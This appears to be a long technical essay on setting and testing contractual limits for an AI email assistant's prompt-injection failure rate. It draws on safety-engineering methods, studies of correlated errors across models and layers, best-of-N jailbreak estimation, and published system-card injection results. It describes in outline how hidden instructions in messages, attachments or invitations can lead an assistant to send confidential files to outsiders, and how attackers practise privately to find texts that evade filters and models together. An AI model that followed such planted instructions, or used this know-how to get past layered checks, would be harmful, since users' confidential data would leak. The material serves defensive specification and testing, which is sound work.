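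Limiting the false-reject rate is fairer to the supplier than limiting the share of alarms that are false, because that share depends on how many attacks arrive, which the supplier doesn't control. If there were only 2,000 attacks a year, just 4 percent of the alarms would be real for the assistant that wrongly blocks 0.1 percent of genuine messages. Testers should measure the false-reject rate on a representative sample of the company's ordinary mail, and measure p on attacks that fit the attack profile.

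### Confidence and the response to a breach

Because a short test without failures proves little, the clause must set a confidence level as well as a limit. Zhao gives the example of accepting a named version of a customer-support assistant only if the 95 percent upper confidence bound on serious failures per billing dispute is below 2.5 percent. Acceptance lasts for a stated period and lapses if the service changes too much. The example concerns reliability, so it has no attack profile, but the mail company can adopt the rest of its structure.

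A rate clause also needs a different response to failure than an absolute clause does, because one wrongful send by the assistant doesn't prove that its failure rate exceeds p0. The company still needs to act on each wrongful send, so the rate clause should set one duty for each incident and another for a proven breach of the limit. After a proven breach, the supplier should repeat the whole test, because a patch may close only the reported route.

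The vague sentence has now become a schedule that the company could attach to a contract:

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Failure | The assistant responds to hidden instructions by trying to send confidential content, in any form, to an outsider whom the user did not choose |
| System | Version 4.2 with the supplier's standard safeguards, measured before the company's recipient check |
| Unit | One reading of one message that carries hidden instructions |
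| Attackers | As described in the attack profile; bribery and tampering before delivery are excluded |
| Limit | p0 for each route: message body, attachment, calendar invitation, linked web page |
| False rejects | No more than 0.01% of genuine messages wrongly blocked |
| Confidence | The 95% upper confidence bound on each rate must be below its limit |
| Validity | Twelve months, or until the model, its instructions, filters or permissions change |
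| After any wrongful send | The supplier explains the cause within five working days |
| After a proven breach of a limit | The company may switch off sending at once; the supplier repairs the assistant and repeats the full test at its own expense |

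## Deriving the limit from the tolerable harm

The mail company's contract still has no number in place of p0. A figure copied from another standard, or based on what the supplier says the assistant can manage, would have no connection with the one leaked file in ten years that the company tolerates. Engineers who design aircraft and nuclear plants get their limits by working backwards from the harm, a method called probabilistic safety assessment. They decide how often the harm may happen, trace the combinations of failures that lead to it, and give each component a share of the total. The arithmetic is easy, but the method is harder to apply to security because attackers can change the probabilities and layers of protection tend to fail on the same inputs.

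### From harm to component

Civil aviation sorts failures by their worst credible effect and sets a highest average probability for each class. These are the limits for large airliners, with the level of rigour that software of each class needs:

| Severity | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Deaths and loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A |
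| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to some passengers | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major | Minor injuries, or far more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | Inconvenience, or slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| No effect | None | None | E |

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) equates the first limit to one catastrophic failure in 114,155 years of flying.

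Two kinds of diagram connect these limits to components. An event tree starts from an initiating event, such as a fire, and branches at each point where a protection could work or fail. A fault tree starts from the harm and works back to its causes. The analyst adds the probabilities of two unlikely failures if either is enough to cause the harm, and multiplies them if the harm requires both and the failures are independent. A minimal cut set is a combination of failures that is enough to cause the harm, but would not be if any one of them were removed. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) includes the term in its glossary for AI developers.

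IEC 61508, the general international standard for functional safety, groups the resulting limits into four safety integrity levels. It measures rarely used protections by their probability of failure on demand and more frequently used ones by their dangerous failures per hour.

| Integrity level | Failure on demand, for at most one demand a year | Dangerous failures per hour, for more frequent or continuous use |
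|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10^−6 to 10^−5 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10^−7 to 10^−6 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10^−8 to 10^−7 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10^−9 to 10^−8 |

Suppose a chemical plant expects a dangerous rise in pressure once in ten years, and its owner tolerates an explosion once in 20,000 years. The relief system may then fail on at most 1 in 2,000 demands, so it needs safety integrity level 3.

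### Why ordinary aircraft software has no failure rate

Aviation applies its numerical limits to hardware only. Software gets one of the five levels in the first table, and a higher level means stricter methods of development and checking. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) explains that the guidelines for aircraft software deliberately avoid failure probabilities. Under these guidelines, a software fault is a mistake in development, which a rigorous enough process should find and correct. Fault trees in aviation therefore leave out software errors.

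Littlewood and Strigini would object that a probability still makes sense because nobody knows which faults remain. Aviation's choice not to assign one to software still has a practical argument in its favour. No test programme can run for 114,000 years, so a number for the most critical software would rest mostly on judgement.

*AI-DAL* (Cox, 2024) proposes similar levels for the security of AI systems, based on the worst harm a failure could do to connected systems, the organisation that runs the AI, and people. This would direct effort to the systems that matter most, but it wouldn't give the mail company its limit, because the levels depend on developers being able to find and remove the errors. For prompt injection, developers can only make the errors rarer.

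Pai makes the same distinction for learned components in aircraft. Developers can't correct every error in such a component, so Pai gives it a failure probability, using the same sum over inputs as Zhao, and puts it in the fault tree beside the hardware.

### A worked example from the runway

Pai's example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a No Entry sign. A camera films the ground ahead, and a neural network looks for the sign in each image. Pai adapts and partly corrects the original assessment, *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024).

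The pilots are supposed to see the sign themselves, and the warning is there in case something distracts them. Losing the warning therefore counts as a minor failure, with a limit of 1 in 1,000 per flight hour. If the pilots relied on the warning alone, its loss would be classed as more severe and every later number would be smaller.

The average flight lasts four hours, which would allow 40 failures in 10,000 flights. Other parts of the system can fail too, so the sign detector's share in the fault tree is a tenth of the total, or 4 in 10,000. An aircraft passes two such signs per flight on average, so Pai halves this to 2 in 10,000. Pai calls the result a limit per flight, although the halving in effect makes it a limit per sign.

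The next step is to get from signs to images. The camera must pick up the sign from at most 85 metres. At 30 knots, the aircraft covers about 46 metres while the pilot reacts and another 20 while it brakes. That leaves a little over a second, in which the network examines 12 images. The software reports a sign if the network finds it in at least six of them, so the system fails when the network misses seven or more. If m is the miss rate per image and the misses are independent, then

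P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, i) × m^i × (1 − m)^(12 − i), for i from 7 to 12

C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the 12 images the network misses. The result reaches 2 in 10,000 when m is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin, and a network with exactly that miss rate would miss about 5 signs in 100,000. Dmitriev and colleagues had used a cruder approximation, which allowed a miss rate of 0.19 and required five detections to report a sign. By the formula above, those values give about 4 missed signs in 10,000, twice the limit.

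So a network that misses one image in ten can be part of a system that misses one sign in 20,000. This depends heavily on the images being independent, and Pai acknowledges that they aren't. Twelve pictures taken within about a second show the same sign in the same light, so if the sign is faded, the network might miss it in all 12. In the extreme case, a network could detect nine signs out of ten in every image and miss the tenth in every image. It would meet the limit of 0.1 per image but miss one sign in ten, which is 500 times too often.

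Pai answers that assuming independence is acceptable when setting the requirement but not when checking it. He says testers must use realistic sequences of images and confirm the limit for whole signs as well as the limit per image. This is sound advice, and it means the limit per image is only a target for the network's developers. Pai also argues that the derived requirements guarantee the safety target by construction, but the faded signs are a counterexample.

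The example also leaves out false alarms and assumes that nobody has tampered with the images.

### The limit for the mail assistant

The mail company's tree is simpler. The initiating event is the arrival of a message with hidden instructions, which happens 20,000 times a year. The assistant follows the instructions with probability p, and the recipient check then misses 5 percent of the wrongful sends. The only minimal cut set contains both failures, so the expected number of leaked files is 20,000 × p × 0.05. The company tolerates 0.1 a year:

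p0 = 0.1 / (20,000 × 0.05) = 1 in 10,000

An assistant exactly at this limit would attempt two wrongful sends a year, and one file would get past the check every ten years. The contract applies p0 to each route separately, so the total stays within its limit however attackers split their messages among attachments, calendar invitations and other routes.

Advertising this assistant as meeting integrity level 4 would be wrong. The figure 1 in 10,000 appears in that row of the table, but its column applies only to functions with at most one demand a year, and the assistant faces about 55 attacks a day. Two wrongful sends a year is a rate of 2.3 × 10^−4 per hour, more than twenty times what even level 1 allows.

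Each input affects p0 in proportion. If there are really 40,000 malicious messages a year, the limit should be 1 in 20,000. That kind of error is familiar from ordinary safety work. The 5 percent is more worrying, because it describes the addresses that attackers have used so far. If they all switched to approved addresses, such as hijacked mailboxes at partner firms, the 0.05 would become 1:

p0 = 0.1 / 20,000 = 5 in a million

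| Share of wrongful sends that go to an approved address | p0 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 25% | 1 in 50,000 |
| 100% | 1 in 200,000 |

The assistant and the check are the same in every row. The twentyfold change in the limit comes entirely from a choice that attackers make, and a test that could support the lowest limit would need about twenty times as many attempts as one that could support the highest.

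### Probabilities that depend on the attacker

Critics made this objection to the US Department of Homeland Security after it began to assess terrorism with methods from reactor safety. Its first bioterrorism assessment, in 2006, ranked 28 disease agents. It used an event tree to combine experts' estimates of the probability that terrorists would choose a given target, choose a given agent and acquire it. Parnell, Borio and colleagues, members of the committee that reviewed the work, complained in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) that the model treated a terrorist's decision like an earthquake. The committee's full report, the National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), also found mathematical errors that had corrupted the results.

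Parnell and colleagues' weakest argument is that an event tree would have dismissed the attacks of 11 September 2001, because multiplying many small probabilities gives a tiny risk for any particular plot. But an event tree adds up the risks of all the plots, and many tiny risks can add up to a large one. Their better argument is that terrorists look for the plot that works best, so the model should calculate the choice of plot rather than take it as an input from experts. The committee suggested three ways to build such a model. In one, the defender spends money, the attacker sees the result and responds, and the defender then deals with the attack using what the money bought.

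Louis Anthony Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, criticised the formula behind many such assessments. In that formula, threat is the probability of an attack and vulnerability is the probability that the attack succeeds. Cox preferred models in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then picks the defence that does best against that response.

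Ezell and colleagues, who supported the formula, replied in 2010 that every probability depends on what the person estimating it knows, whether the subject is a terrorist or a flood, and that there is "no fundamental difference" between the two. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, answered with a set of small examples. In one, the defender's experts rank five attacks from most to least likely, and the ranking becomes wrong because the attacker sees it. The attacker avoids the top two because the defender will be ready for them and the bottom two because they probably won't work, and carries out the third.

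Their next example doesn't require a leak. Attack A has a 30 percent chance of success and attack B has 60 percent. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded undefended. The defender can cut the deaths from a successful attack to 100,000 by defending against only one of them, or to 200,000 by defending against both. If the attacker knows only these probabilities, it should prefer B, so the obvious choice is to defend only against B. If the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work, it switches to A in the 40 percent of cases where B won't. Defending against both is then better, even though the defender's probabilities are correct, because the attacker has more information. It saves 576,000 lives on average, compared with 540,000 for defending only against B.

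Past data can mislead in the same way. Brown and Cox invented these figures for two kinds of attacker:

| Attackers | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B works about twice as well as A for both kinds of attacker, and looks safe only because the elite have rarely tried it. A defender who sees only the last row will strengthen the defences against A, and if that pushes the elite towards B, more attacks will succeed. The mail company's logs could be misleading in the same way. Hijacked partner mailboxes might account for few of the past attacks because they take some skill to obtain, rather than because they work badly.

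Ezell reasonably objected that toy examples don't show whether the critics' own methods would work on a real terrorism problem. The examples can still refute the formula, because a single counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. Ezell and colleagues are right that a defender can put a probability on anything, including an enemy's decision. But once the defender spends money based on that probability, the enemy can adjust, and the probability may no longer hold.

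### What survives of the calculation

These criticisms affect some numbers in the mail company's tree more than others. The company decides how much harm to tolerate. The failure rate p describes how the assistant responds to attackers of a stated kind, and testers can at least try to measure it. The attackers choose the number of messages and the address.

For quantities like these, Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation. The defender lists all the probabilities consistent with what is known, then chooses the action with the smallest worst-case expected loss. Taken literally, this gives the mail company a limit of 5 in a million. But in that worst case, every one of the 20,000 messages comes from a hijacked partner mailbox, even those sent by people who have simply copied a published attack. The supplier might also charge a great deal for a rate that low, or refuse to promise it.

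The company can instead improve its own check by attaching a list of permitted readers to every confidential file. It can then keep p0 at 1 in 10,000, provided the check stops 95 percent of wrongful sends even when attackers know how it works. The company is responsible for meeting that condition and should test the check against informed attackers before it signs. Attackers can still send more messages, so the calculation also needs a limit on attempts.

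Recent AI risk models use ranges for uncertain inputs. Murray and colleagues at the safety organisation SaferAI multiply four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that every step of an attack succeeds, and the damage. They built the method to estimate how much AI helps criminals attack other people, but the factors also suit the mail company. Its 20,000 messages could come from 200 attackers who each send the 100 that the attack profile allows. Experts give a most likely value and an interval for each factor, and a computer repeatedly draws random values to produce a distribution of yearly damage.

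For the mail company, ranges would mainly show how little it knows. Suppose it knows only that there are between 5,000 and 80,000 malicious messages a year, and that between 5 and 100 percent of wrongful sends would go to an approved address. Then p0 could be from 4 in 10,000 to about 1 in a million. With a range this wide, the company would probably spend its money on improving the check, to narrow the second factor, before it argued with the supplier over the limit.

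Using ranges doesn't resolve the critics' objections, however, because experts still supply the number of attackers and attempts as inputs. Brown and Cox cite research in which expert forecasts of what political leaders and combatants would do were slightly worse than random guesses. Murray and colleagues have few experts on both AI and the relevant crimes, so they also explore using language models to make the estimates. They acknowledge having little data on actual harm to check the results against. Their approach is more useful for exposing assumptions than for supplying a number to rely on in a contract.

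### Two layers that fail together

The supplier will probably try to meet p0 with more than one layer, such as a model trained to resist hidden instructions and a filter that screens messages before the model reads them. If each layer misses 1 percent of attacks and the misses are independent, 1 attack in 10,000 gets past both, which is the limit. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) sets out the same argument for AI safety techniques, where it leads to a failure probability of one in ten billion. That figure depends heavily on whether the techniques are really independent, which is the question in the paper's title.

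Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact formula for two components with failure rates p₁ and p₂:

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between their failures, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if two equally good components always fail together. If both failure rates are 1 percent and the correlation is 0.1, the first term is 1 in 10,000 and the second is 9.9 in 10,000. The layers together miss about 11 in 10,000 attacks, so the mail company would lose about one file a year instead of one every ten years.

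Safety engineers usually make this correction with the beta factor, which goes back to Fleming and is still the default method in IEC 61508. They divide a component's failures into those that happen independently and those with a common cause, such as a power cut, that disables all the layers at once. If q is the failure probability of each layer and β is the share with a common cause, then

P(both fail) ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)²

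When q is 1 percent and β is a tenth, this also gives about 11 in 10,000. Nearly all of that comes from the common cause, a pattern that *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026) points out in a discussion of safety at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Making the independent failures rarer would barely help. To get back to 1 in 10,000 with the same β, each layer could miss only about 1 attack in 1,000.

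Well-designed redundant equipment has a β of roughly 1 to 10 percent, according to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026). Engineers keep it low by giving the layers different sensors, technologies and power supplies. These differences help less when a component misjudges a situation than when a part breaks. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) notes that using different sensors in a car can reduce such shared weaknesses but not eliminate them.

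### Evidence that software shares its failures

Writing programs separately doesn't make their failures independent either. Knight and Leveson (1986) ran a million test inputs on each of 27 versions of a program, which people at two universities had written independently from the same specification. Several versions failed on the same input much more often than independence would predict. *Correlated Failures in Hybrid Post-Quantum and Quantum Key Distribution* (2026) still cites the experiment as evidence of common-cause failure in software, along with an explanation by Eckhardt and Lee.

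Their explanation is that some inputs are harder than others for everyone. Suppose 2 percent of malicious messages are hard to recognise, and two filters that share no code, data or staff each miss half of the hard messages at random and catch all the easy ones. Each filter misses 1 percent of malicious messages overall. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same message 1 time in 10,000. But a hard message gets past both filters a quarter of the time, so together they miss 0.5 percent, or 50 in 10,000, which is 50 times as many.

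Language models have a lot in common, including much of their training text, and studies keep finding that they make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a test question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models evaluate the same items and found that the panel was equivalent to about two independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1 percent of the items, whereas independent errors would be expected to produce less than one such item in the whole set.

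The problem may grow as models improve, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an even higher correlation, an average of 0.77, between the forecasting errors of models from three companies. Forecasting errors are weak evidence about attack filters, though, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

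Buying the two layers from different companies may do little to stop them from missing the same attacks. Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs drawn from 15 models, using a simple classifier to read from each model's internal activity whether it judged a statement to be true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. The drop in correlation had little effect because the models' individual error rates were high enough that much of the overlap would have occurred even with independent errors. At error rates near 1 percent, the correlation term in the formula dominates, so the same drop would matter more. It still wouldn't be enough, because two layers that each miss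 1 percent of attacks, with a correlation of 0.26, would both miss about 27 attacks in 10,000.

A different kind of mechanism helps more than a different supplier. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested layers that decide whether to allow an AI agent's proposed action. One layer was a set of 174 fixed rules that matched text patterns, and the others were language models. The comparison used 560 actions that the layers should have blocked.

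| Pair of layers | Missed by each | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

About half of the actions that one model missed also got past the other. If two layers each missed 1 percent of attacks and half of those misses were shared, together they would miss about 50 attacks in 10,000. The second layer would halve the failure rate, but the supplier had counted on it to divide the rate by a hundred.

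A layer's individual score was also a poor guide to what it added to the combined system. Yang gave the rule layer an extra set of rules for cloud services, which cut its own misses by 20 percent. The combined system still let through the same actions as before, because the models already caught everything that the new rules caught. Five of the conclusions reversed when Yang counted actions that a layer referred to a human reviewer as stopped instead of missed, so the mail company's contract should specify how to count messages that the filter refers to an employee.

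Yang's rules and models failed almost independently, but Yang doesn't claim full independence, and no attacker was adapting to the layers. On a set of actions that the rules hadn't been designed for, the rules alone missed 53 percent. An attacker who knew the rules could do better still by writing an action that matches none of the patterns and then rewording it until the model also accepts it, which would make the attacker a common cause of both failures. The same reasoning applies to the mail company's multiplication of p by 5 percent, because one email can contain both a persuasive instruction and an approved address, even though the model and the recipient check work in completely different ways.

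The supplier therefore shouldn't be free to show that it meets the limit by multiplying rates from separate tests. The company can fill in the blank in its schedule like this:

*The limit p0 is 1 in 10,000 for each route. It applies to the model and the supplier's safeguards together, and the supplier shall demonstrate it by attacking the complete system.*

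## Allowing for repeated attempts and attackers who learn

The limit of 1 in 10,000 applies to one attempt, and attackers rarely stop at one. If every attempt succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

because (1 − p)^k is the chance that all k fail. An assistant that exactly meets the mail company's limit has a 9.5 percent chance of attempting at least one wrongful send in 1,000 malicious messages. Over the company's 20,000 messages a year, the chance is 86 percent. The company already allowed for this when it derived the limit. The assumption of independence is more of a problem. An attacker who finds a text that works can send it again, and the second attempt may be far more likely to succeed than the first.

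### Two assistants with the same average

Suppose two assistants both fail on 1 in 10,000 attempts when a tester picks attack texts at random. Assistant A can fall for any text, but only on 1 run in 10,000. Assistant B follows 1 text in 10,000 every time and never follows the rest. An attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has these chances of at least one success:

| What the attacker sends | Assistant A | Assistant B |
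|---|---|---|
| The same untested text every time | 9.5% | 0.01% |
| A new text every time | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| A text that has worked before | 9.5% | 100% |

A text that has worked before is no use against A, because it only worked by luck. Against B it works every time.

The company's attack profile gives each attacker 10,000 trial runs on a private subscription and then 100 messages to the company. Against A, an attacker succeeds about once by chance in the trial runs and learns nothing useful, so 200 such attackers would cause about two wrongful sends a year in total. Against B, an attacker who tries 10,000 different texts has a 63 percent chance of finding one that works, and can then send it 100 times. The 200 attackers would cause about 12,600 wrongful sends a year, and about 630 files would get past the recipient check, while the company tolerates 0.1 a year. B would still pass a test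 that used random texts.

The clause must therefore measure the failure rate after the attacker has practised:

*The limit p0 applies to messages sent after the practice that the attack profile allows. The tester shall take the text that did best in practice and measure its failure rate in new runs.*

The tester needs the new runs because the best result from practice is partly luck. Against A, the one text that worked did so on its only try, and only further runs would show that its true success rate is 1 in 10,000. The tester should also repeat the practice several times, since a single round against B has a 37 percent chance of finding nothing.

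### Failure rates that vary between attacks

Most assistants probably lie somewhere between A and B. The probability that a text works on one run varies from text to text, and statisticians often describe such variation with a beta distribution, a curve for quantities between 0 and 1. Two numbers, α and β, set the shape of the curve, and the average failure rate is α / (α + β). For a fixed average, a small α means that nearly all texts are almost useless and a few work often.

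If a text works the first time an attacker tries it, the chance that it will work again is

(α + 1) / (α + β + 1)

| α | β | Average failure rate | Chance that a text works again after one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,999 | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| 0.01 | 99.99 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 0.01% | 50% |

A test that tried each text once would give all three assistants the same score, but an attacker who reused a text that had worked would succeed 2,500 times as often against the third assistant as against the first.

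Variation between texts helps the defender against attackers who don't learn. If each attacker picks one text at random and keeps resending it, their average success rate is at most 1 − (1 − p)^k. Variation lowers the average because many attackers are stuck with texts that will hardly ever work. Once attackers can find and share the best texts, their average success rate can exceed 1 − (1 − p)^k.

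### Predicting many attempts from a small test

The safest way to learn what happens after k attempts is to make k attempts on each test case and count. *DUMA-Bench* (Aleksandrov, Kochnev and colleagues, 2026) runs each of its 35 security tasks five times per model. It calculates the chance that the agent stays safe throughout k runs for each task, then averages over the tasks. Averaging first can give the wrong answer. Suppose an agent stays safe on one task in all five runs and fails another in all five. Its average failure rate is 50 percent, so the simple formula gives a 97 percent chance of at least one failure in five runs. The true figure is 0 for one task and 100 percent for the other, which averages 50 percent. This method needs no assumption about how the rate varies, but five runs can't show what would happen in a hundred.

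Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use the beta distribution to fill that gap. Their method, SABER, predicts the success of jailbreaks rather than prompt injections. The tester makes n attempts at each of a set of harmful requests and counts the successes for each. A computer then finds the α and β that make those counts most likely. If S(n) is the share of requests that succeeded at least once in n attempts, the predicted share after a larger number N is

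S(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − S(n)) × (n/N)^α

For example, if 60 percent of requests succeed within 100 attempts and α is 0.3, the prediction for 1,000 attempts is 80 percent. With a smaller α, the success rate grows more slowly from that point, because more of the remaining requests are very hard to break.

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 harmful requests, with three automated attackers, two models and two graders. From 100 attempts per request, it predicted the success rate after 1,000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25, but the individual results average 1.66.) Putting each request's measured rate into the simple formula instead gave an error of 12.04 points. That method predicts too few successes because it assumes that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed. SABER's worst error was also an underestimate, of about 6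 points.

The same experiments show why single-attempt rates are a poor basis for comparison. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attacker that randomly altered letters did worse on the first attempt than one trained to write its own additions to the prompt, but overtook it by the 15th. The ranking of two assistants could also reverse over repeated attempts, so a buyer who compared them on single attempts might choose the wrong one.

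SABER would be hard to use on an assistant with a failure rate as low as the mail company wants. The attacks in the experiments eventually succeeded on at least 72 percent of requests, which provided plenty of data for fitting. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, running each of 159 attack texts 100 times would produce only about one or two successes in total, far too few to estimate α. The method also assumes that an attacker keeps drawing attempts from the same source, so it accounts for persistence but not learning.

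Even the beta distribution may not fit. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives that model's failure rates in a test by Gray Swan as 4.7 percent at one attempt, 33.6 percent at ten and 63 percent at 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been 38 percent at ten and 99 percent at 100. A beta distribution with α = 1 and β = 20.3 nearly matches the first two figures but predicts 83 percent at 100 attempts. Most likely, the test included some cases that the model almost never got wrong. In a beta distribution every case eventually fails, so SABER can overestimate the danger when some attacks cannot work.

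### Injection rates that laboratories publish

Developers describe their safety tests in system cards, which they publish when they release a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, has some of the most detailed figures on prompt injection. The first test in the card is a benchmark that Gray Swan built with the UK and US governments' AI institutes and several developers. It has 37 scenarios in which an agent writes code, uses tools or operates a graphical interface. Gray Swan took 1,804 attacks from public competitions, choosing those that worked on many models. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who include staff of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, describe one such competition. Anthropic left out models that had been targets in the competitions, because attackers had tailored their attacks to those models.

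| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, failed within 15 attempts 9.2 percent of the time, and most others failed between 24 and 53 percent. For Opus 5 and Fable 5, the failure rates at 15 attempts are lower than they would be if the attempts were independent, which suggests that some scenarios are weaker than others. Fable 5.1 failed five times in 7,124 runs, too few to show a pattern.

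These attacks were fixed in advance. For a tougher test, Gray Swan trained an automated attacker called Shade on 40 coding scenarios, using earlier Claude models. It then ran Shade on newer models in the same scenarios, with 200 attempts per scenario. Anthropic reports the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which at least one did. The last column below adds the number of scenarios that would have failed if every attempt had the same, independent chance of success. Probes are safeguards that inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it.

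| Model (with extended reasoning) | Successful attempts | Scenarios that failed | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, no probes | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 40 |
| Fable 5.1, probes | 2.05% | 18 of 40 | 39 |
| Opus 5, no probes | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 40 |
| Opus 5, probes | 0.39% | 11 of 40 | 22 |
| Sonnet 5, no probes | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 18 |
| Sonnet 5, probes | 0.09% | 5 of 40 | 7 |

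In every row, the failures are concentrated in fewer scenarios than would be expected by chance. With probes, attempts on Opus 5 succeeded about one-seventh as often, but the number of scenarios with a failure fell only from 27 to 11. The scenario count matters more to a persistent attacker.

Most of Fable 5.1's results in this test came from another model, because a filter for cybersecurity content sent 95 percent of the answered requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Shade had no success on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The mail company's contract should therefore define the version to include any model that can answer in place of the named one.

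Gray Swan then trained a stronger version of Shade, for longer and on more varied attacks. Against Opus 5 without probes, the share of successful attempts rose from 2.68 to 90.93 percent. With probes it rose from 0.39 to 18.21 percent, and all 40 scenarios failed at least once. The model was the same, so the whole increase came from what the attacker had learned. Anthropic calls the test highly permissive because real attackers don't know the exact system they will face and risk detection if they keep trying. The first reason applies less to the mail assistant, since anyone can subscribe to the product and practise on it, though without the company's own files and settings.

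Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test. A successor to Fable 5.1 followed in November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Other developers have published less. In June 2026, VentureBeat found that OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5 and that neither Google nor Meta showed how success grew with the number of attempts. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports a score for a later OpenAI model that implies a failure rate of 2.87 percent. With 100 attempts at each test case, an attacker's success rate would stay at 2.87 percent if the same few cases failed every time, but would reach 95 percent if the attempts were independent and all cases were equally hard. A buyer should therefore ask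 for the success rate at several numbers of attempts and for the number of cases that ever failed.

### Limits on the number of attempts

A requirement can also restrict how many attempts an attacker gets. If the company accepts a chance R that one attacker will cause at least one wrongful send, the number of messages it can allow is

k = ln(1 − R) / ln(1 − p)

With R at 1 percent and p at 1 in 10,000, k is 100, the number in the attack profile. The profile only describes an attacker, so somebody has to enforce the limit of 100. FIPS 140-2 could limit guesses per minute because every guess went through one device. For the mail company, a cap on messages from each outside address would only slow attackers down, because they can switch addresses.

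Detection can do some of the same work. Suppose each failed attempt has a chance d of exposing the attacker, and the company then shuts the attacker out. The chance that the attacker succeeds before that happens is

p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

At the company's limit, this is about 9 percent if d is 0.1 percent, and about 1 percent if d is 1 percent, however many messages the attacker is willing to send. The formula fails if the attacker can return under another name, or has practiced enough on a private account to avoid most failed attempts.

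A lockout on the assistant is harder to evade than one on the sender. At p0, the recipient check should stop about two wrongful sends a year. Three in one day would happen by chance about once in 100,000 years, so they almost certainly mean that someone has a text that works repeatedly. If that happens, the company can have its mail server suspend everything the assistant sends to outsiders. Attackers could trigger the lockout deliberately, but only with a text that works, and then the company would want sending suspended anyway. The check also blocks some messages that employees meant to send, so a person has to confirm what caused the blocks. The lockout never triggers if the attacker uses an approved address, because the check lets the file through.

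### Copied attacks and the time to repair

A limit per sender does little once a working attack text spreads, because a thousand people could each send one copy without reaching a limit of 100. If forty people at a partner firm share a sales address, a limit suited to one person will block genuine mail, but a higher limit gives anyone who hijacks the account more attempts. The company should therefore also count near-identical messages across all senders and recipients, though an attacker can avoid this count by rewording the text enough.

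When attackers practise on the supplier's service, only the supplier can see it. The supplier can limit each customer's trial runs and investigate accounts that keep feeding the assistant hidden instructions. But attackers can split their practice among several accounts or practise on another model. Anthropic's browser test used attacks developed on Claude Opus 4.7. They still succeeded in 29 of 1,100 attempts on Fable 5.1 without safeguards, though none succeeded with the strongest safeguards on.

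Once a text is in circulation, the damage depends mainly on how quickly the supplier and the company react. If every malicious message that reached the company carried a copy of a text that works half the time, there would be about 27 wrongful sends a day, and on average more than one file a day would get past the check. The company would use up its yearly tolerance in less than two hours. The draft contract gives the supplier five working days to explain a wrongful send, which is far too long for a text like this.

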